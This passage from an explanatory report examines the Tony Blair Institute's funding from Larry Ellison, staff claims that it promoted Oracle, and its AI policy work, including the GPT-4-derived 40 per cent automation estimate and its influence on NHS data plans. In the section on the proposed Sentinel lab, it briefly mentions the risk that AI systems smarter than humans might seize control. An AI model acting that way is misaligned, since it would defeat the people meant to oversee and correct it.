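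Ellison's money best explains the speed and size of the change. The large gifts began in 2021, between the two dates in TBI's own comparison of technology support. TBI credited the foundation with supporting Tech for Development, the programme that brought technology into its advisory work. A pledge worth nearly two years' turnover also let TBI hire for the long term. In September 2022 it expected to have around 700 staff by the end of that year, more than twice its average for 2021. The main evidence against this explanation is that the foundation described every grant, including the $10 million in 2020, as support for "effective governance work in Africa", with no mention of technology. But such descriptions are usually brief, and TBI still used the partnership for Tech for Development.

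The three explanations are compatible. Most likely, Blair's beliefs made technology a theme, the pandemic gave governments a use for it, and Ellison's money made it the institute's main business within two years. The least certain part is how TBI would have spent $33 million from a donor with no software company.

### The investigation and the claim of "tech sales"

Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale published their investigation in September 2025. The reporters interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained government documents under freedom of information law. More than a dozen of the former staff had advised or written recommendations for governments across nine countries in Africa and other developing regions.

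Many of those interviewed said that the culture changed after Ellison's large donations. Consultants from McKinsey took senior posts and clashed with colleagues who had worked in development. Oracle employees began putting meetings in TBI advisers' calendars to "scope out opportunities" in the countries where the advisers worked. Regular joint calls followed, and by 2023 TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats. One former employee described the work as "a lot like tech sales and tech PR". Another recalled that officials in Kenya heard about Oracle's products so often that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Pay at the top also rose, from $400,000 for TBI's best-paid director in 2018 to $1.26 million for its top earner in 2023.

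Two employees said sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, one of the few who spoke under his own name, was a data analyst in the Africa team in 2022 and 2023. He said that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable electricity and cyberattacks, and that TBI steered countries with widespread hunger and unemployment towards projects using drones and AI.

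Anonymous former employees are not a random sample, and people who left unhappy are probably more willing to talk to reporters. *Tony’s minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that TBI accused the investigators of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" when they asked about a different story in September 2026. Still, several of the claims are specific, and 29 people is a lot for an organisation that averaged 514 staff in 2022. The account from Kenya is especially useful for identifying the cause. Former staff there described a broad programme narrowing to Oracle's technology within an existing office, and a general enthusiasm for technology would not explain the preference for one supplier.

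In 2020, when the institute offered technology support to a fifth of its client countries, Ellison's foundation had already given at least $10 million and the Oracle project had started. Agência Pública's version of the investigation therefore overstates the point when it describes that year as "before the Ellison money", although the largest gifts did come later.

TBI denied that it promotes Oracle. A spokesperson said that the two are separate entities that collaborate to help some of the world's poorest countries, and that TBI does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. TBI added that governments alone choose their suppliers and that it takes no part in their purchasing. This answers the charge that TBI arranged contracts for Oracle, but it only partly addresses the accounts of staff, who were mostly describing an earlier stage, when advisers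 suggest what a government might need and which companies could provide it.

Some former staff also worried about lock-in, where a customer finds it too costly or difficult to leave a supplier. One said that Oracle's cloud services risked trapping governments in systems that were free at first but that they would have to pay for later. In 2021, when Rwanda was recording vaccinations on Oracle's free system, its government invited bids for a different database, complaining of the "very high cost" of support and licences for the Oracle systems it was already paying for. The free period for the health records runs until about 2030, and the prices that Ghana, Rwanda and Senegal will pay after that are not public.

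## AI policy since 2023 and the dispute over the institute's independence

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party, published the first of a series of joint reports called *A New National Purpose*. They wanted a "strategic state" organised around science and technology, including biotechnology and climate technology as well as AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state*. Four months later they devoted a report to AI, which they called the highest priority within that agenda. They returned to biotechnology in January 2024, but their February 2025 report on research funding again centred on AI and called for a special visa for AI talent, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair calls for UK to create new ‘global talent AI visa’* (2025). In May 2024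 TBI also began a series of papers called "Governing in the Age of AI", a phrase it now uses for all its work.

These papers were mostly about Britain. As their proposals reached ministers, the argument about TBI's donors followed.

### Sentinel and the AI Safety Institute

In their June 2023 report, *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague listed risks from AI, including that systems smarter than humans might seize control (Blair and Hague, 2023). They did not want to leave safety to companies, because competition pushes them to put other things first. They also thought the government could not regulate systems that its own experts did not understand.

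They proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its main job would be to test advanced AI systems and find ways to interpret and control them, while developing regulation alongside the research. It would also keep the government's knowledge close to the frontier, for example by judging whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and could help coordinate a slowdown. It would fund kinds of AI that might be easier to understand than large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In time Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator, and companies might have to pass its tests before supplying their most capable models to governments.

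Blair and Hague warned that the laboratory could fail without a technical expert in charge, tight security and enough money. For comparison, they noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had once had a budget of about £1 billion a year. To help pay for Sentinel, they proposed ending the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which they thought had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge.

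The government took up part of this. It had launched a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and that November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. In *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, Blair and Hague (2025) counted the institute as progress. It did much of the testing they had wanted from Sentinel, but it had no power to regulate and relied on companies to volunteer their models. The Turing Institute was still publishing on AI in 2025. The taskforce came two months before the report, so Blair and Hague probably encouraged the policy but did not start it.

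### The argument for a Reimagined State

At TBI's annual conference in July 2023, Blair said technology would let politicians "not just reform the state" but "reimagine it entirely", according to LBC's *Failing to master AI could see retreat of progressive politics* (2023). TBI calls this thesis the Reimagined State and set it out most fully in *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (2026).

The argument starts from the cost of labour. A nurse can treat only one patient at a time, so output per nurse hardly grows, but nurses' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where output does grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), an earlier paper from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), added that governments respond by delaying investment and holding down wages. Good staff leave, queues lengthen and the service gets worse, a cycle TBI calls the "doom loop".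 If this is right, neither higher spending nor cuts will help for long, and governments have to provide services with less labour, which TBI thinks they can do with AI.

To support the diagnosis, TBI reports that between 2019 and 2024 the resources going into British public services rose by almost 25 per cent and their output by only 14 per cent. That implies a fall in productivity of about 9 per cent, but elsewhere the same paper puts public-sector productivity 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, presumably on a different measure. Either way, Baumol's cost disease is better at explaining why productivity might not grow than why it fell. The pandemic and its backlogs are the more obvious cause, and a government could recover from those without rebuilding the state.

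TBI's plan has three layers:

- **Digital identity.** Every citizen would have one, linking them to the services they qualify for and giving them control over their data.
- **Shared platforms.** A national health platform, for example, would grow out of the existing NHS App.
- **Live analysis.** Software would look for patterns in millions of interactions, so that officials could step in before a problem became a crisis.

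Ministers would then set thresholds and watch live data instead of waiting for inspections. Money would go to whatever worked rather than into fixed budgets for institutions. This is close to the method of Blair's old delivery unit, but data would be compared with targets continuously instead of every two or three months.

TBI wrote the 2024 paper with Faculty, a British AI company that stood to gain if the government bought more AI. They called for an "AI Mission Control" in Downing Street and a digital assistant for every citizen, and estimated the net benefit at £40 billion a year.

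*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that public servants used generative AI often, but mainly for administrative work. Staff in social welfare and housing, for instance, used it heavily for meeting minutes. This saves time, but it is still a more modest use of AI than services that predict what citizens will need.

### How TBI arrived at 40 per cent

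TBI published a fuller estimate of the savings in July 2024, days after Labour returned to power. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of the tasks public-sector workers do. Some newspapers reported this as the much stronger claim that AI could do 40 per cent of the work. TBI itself estimated that AI could save a fifth of workers' time.

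The researchers started from O*NET, an American database that breaks nearly 1,000 occupations into 19,281 tasks. They decided that asking human experts about each task would make the analysis "intractable", so they used GPT-4, a model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 first sorted every task by features that affect whether AI can do it. The researchers fed its answers into a second prompt containing a provisional judgement on the task. GPT-4 then chose a suitable type of AI tool, estimated how much time it would save and assessed whether it would be worth the cost. TBI combined the results with British survey data on who does which job.

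When TBI converted the time saved into money, it left out the gains for 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions such as nursing, because it assumed they would do less unpaid overtime. That reduced the saving from a fifth of all working time to a sixth, worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs. To save the full sum, the government would have to employ about a million fewer people. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) reported 1.15 million lost jobs, a figure from a related paper. TBI said the government could instead spend the savings on more frontline staff.

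Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared the institute's use of ChatGPT to writing down the answers from a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, and said that prompting the model in two different ways did not make it reliable, according to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024). The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in the Taipei Times that American job descriptions fit the NHS poorly and that each of the model's steps could introduce errors.

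TBI replied that it had given the model a rubric for classifying tasks and refined it on about 200 of them, comparing the answers with expert assessments and published studies. It said it had then checked that the final time savings matched real uses of AI, and added that Blair had told the conference that such predictions could not be precise. By its own account, TBI had only written the model better instructions, though it described this as having "trained a version of ChatGPT".

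The checks have some value, though they covered only 200 tasks, about 1 per cent of the total. In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, Card complained that TBI had not given enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. He also thought most critics had missed the deeper problem that human experts would struggle with the same question. For example, someone who analyses data for a landscaping plan probably uses some form of AI already, and better AI would change the task instead of just taking it over.

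In June 2025 the Turing Institute, whose AI work Blair and Hague had wanted to end, produced an estimate very similar to TBI's. It found that generative AI could support 41 per cent of public-sector work, with 49 per cent in education and 33 per cent in health care, according to BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. This is only mild evidence for TBI's figure, because "support" could mean saving a minute or an hour. AI has improved a lot since GPT-4, so 40 per cent is probably too low by now as an estimate of what the technology can do. Figures such as the £37 billion are shakier, because they also depend on how quickly the government adopts the tools and whether it then cuts the jobs.

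### NHS data and the National Data Library

The best-documented case of TBI's proposals reaching government concerns health records. The NHS's records go back to 1948 and are deeper and broader than any other country's, but many separate bodies hold them. In May 2024, two months before the general election, TBI proposed that the government take "two radical actions", creating a "single front door" to NHS data and hosting the data outside the NHS while keeping control of the programme. Geoghegan and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to trace what happened next.

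Less than two months after Labour's victory, the Department of Health invited in Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy. Felix Greaves, who ran the department's digital policy, asked her to help design a large public consultation on GP data and a digital health ID. Officials had briefed him to tell her that the department needed to learn from earlier scandals, which had made the public more opposed to sharing data with private firms. Refsum then joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan. The finished plan contained both of TBI's ideas. A new health data research service would act as "a single, secure gateway". The government would provide most of the money, and Wellcome, a medical research charity, would host the service.

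The National Data Library was a broader project to make data from across government available for research and AI. Labour had promised it in its manifesto but gave little detail. Blair stressed its importance to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company in Oxford that Ellison funds. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that countries should unify their data for AI, and that the NHS's data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published its paper on the library, in which it called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose" (Horton, 2025, *Tony Blair Institute backs National Data Library*). TBI had presumably started the paper before Ellison spoke, so the shared word is better evidence of shared views than of instructions from him. In May Kyle told his officials to work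 with TBI and emailed them the institute's "initial scoping work".

TBI also had staff inside Kyle's department. Tom Westgarth, a co-author of the 2023 AI report and of *Governing in the Age of AI*, joined the small team preparing the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. When the plan came out in January 2025, Blair and Hague praised it in The Times for including many of the measures they had advocated, but did not mention Westgarth. Shone (2026) later reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that TBI had hired the senior civil servant leading the government's AI programme and then seconded them straight back to their old job. The Ellison Institute and Faculty had also placed people in the department.

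Blair and Hague had publicly recommended this kind of exchange in 2023 because the government lacked people who understood AI. They also wanted a "not onerous" code of conduct to stop industry from capturing its regulators. The government responded to the investigation by saying that it consults a wide range of stakeholders and publishes details of ministers' meetings.

The evidence of influence is strong for health data. TBI proposed two specific ideas, its policy director helped advise on the plan, and the plan adopted both ideas. However, the documents do not show who added them, and others also wanted easier access to NHS data. The evidence is weaker for the library, because people were still arguing in September 2025 about what it should be.

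### The charge that TBI favours Oracle

Geoghegan and colleagues asked who would benefit from joining up the data, because Oracle had earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022 and its founder was TBI's largest known donor. They pointed to an August 2024 paper in which TBI saw a good case for basing new digital health records on a system that Oracle already ran, and called using a system from Oracle's rival Palantir "a controversial option". TBI later recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, all Oracle clients.

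TBI replied, as it had about its work in Africa, that it does not advocate for any supplier and leaves the choice to governments. In 2024 a spokesman told Olson that Blair was not recommending Oracle to the British government. Benedict Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, has said that there is no conflict of interest and that donations are ringfenced.

Some of the evidence supports TBI's claim to favour no provider. In its paper with Faculty, TBI named Oracle alongside Microsoft, Google and Amazon as possible cloud suppliers, and it wanted more competition and for departments to choose between suppliers. A charity is to host the health data service, and Geoghegan and colleagues did not report any British contract that Oracle had won through TBI's advice. But the August 2024 paper is hard to reconcile with TBI's claim, because comparing one company's system more favourably than another's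 is advice about suppliers, even if the reasons are good.

Oracle sells databases and cloud services, so it could also profit from almost any plan to join up government data, even if TBI doesn't name the company. Its competitors could profit too. TBI's staff could believe everything they write and still give advice that suits their main donor.

### TBI's own software

TBI has started to build its own products. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, reported in 2026 that it had launched an "AI Incubator" the previous spring. According to current and former staff, the team was building tools on top of existing language models and hoped to sell them to governments, particularly in the Gulf. They said Ellison had planned to fund the incubator but changed his mind, so TBI took the money from elsewhere in the organisation. It laid off dozens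 of people towards the end of 2025. One former employee called the idea of competing with technology companies "insane". Its supporters thought TBI had an advantage because it knew more about how governments work. TBI declined to comment.

In May 2026 Politico reported that TBI would open a centre for "leading in the age of AI" that autumn and restructure the organisation, including its Brussels office. The story survives in a repost, Viral Showbiz Pinay's *Tony Blair’s consultancy doubles down on AI and restructures in Europe* (2026). It is unclear whether the centre has opened. By 1 December *The Reimagined State*, on TBI's website, listed two new tools whose names suggest a link to the centre. CentreAI Policy helps policymakers turn complex issues into policy options, and CentreAI Codify converts a country's laws into a form that computers can read. CentreAI Policy sounds much like an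 unfinished product that former staff had described, which would take in a government's policies and "come up with something". If TBI sells these tools, it will be a technology supplier with a direct interest in what its client governments buy.

In July 2026 Blair also visited Ethiopia's state AI institute and offered TBI's technical help with developing and deploying AI, according to allAfrica's *Tony Blair Backs Ai-Driven Public Service Reform* (2026).

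### The warning against a "techlash"

On 21 September 2026 TBI released papers on AI in government. It argued that an AI-enabled state needs a stronger centre to drive the change, and that independent checks on AI systems, which it calls AI assurance, would build trust and help the economy, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate*. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, reported that Blair warned leaders not to give in to a "techlash", the growing public hostility to AI. Blair argued that countries which had failed to absorb earlier technologies had fallen further and further behind. He also wanted AI to be central to intelligence operations, according to Harding (2026), in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*.

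That message came at an awkward time, because Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just left the AI company Anthropic with a warning that developers were "gambling with our lives", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced systems. TBI still wanted far more independent testing, much as Blair and Hague had in 2023, and a government can use existing AI quickly while wanting the most advanced systems to be developed slowly. But the emphasis had changed since 2023, when Blair and Hague imagined a state laboratory helping to coordinate a slowdown. By 2026 Blair worried mainly that governments would be too slow.

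Two days later, the Labour politician Andy Burnham said that governments must make the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. Blair and Hague had made a similar case for democratic control in 2023.

### The corporate network

A new dispute about money began the same week. TBI was charging companies $25,000 a year or more to join its Global Network for Change, according to internal documents that Geoghegan and his colleagues obtained. The members included BP, Uber, Amazon and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. TBI offered them networking at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the arrangement "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former employee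 recalled a colleague warning staff not to make it sound as though companies were paying for access.

TBI denied any impropriety, saying it had broken no rules and did not lobby on behalf of members. In a second story a week later, an anonymous source claimed that at least one company had paid £500,000 and that TBI charged "whatever we could get away with". TBI refused to answer questions about this and said it would no longer engage with the reporters.

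The £500,000 figure comes from one unnamed source. The offer of a role in policy programmes comes from TBI's own documents and matters more, because it lets paying companies take part in work that TBI presents to governments as its own advice. Amazon's membership also complicates the charge about Oracle, since Amazon is one of Oracle's main competitors in cloud services. It is difficult to establish what members received in practice. Britain's lobbying rules do not cover informal meetings between ministers and businesses, and earlier in 2026 the government's Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended that ministers disclose their meetings at party conferences.
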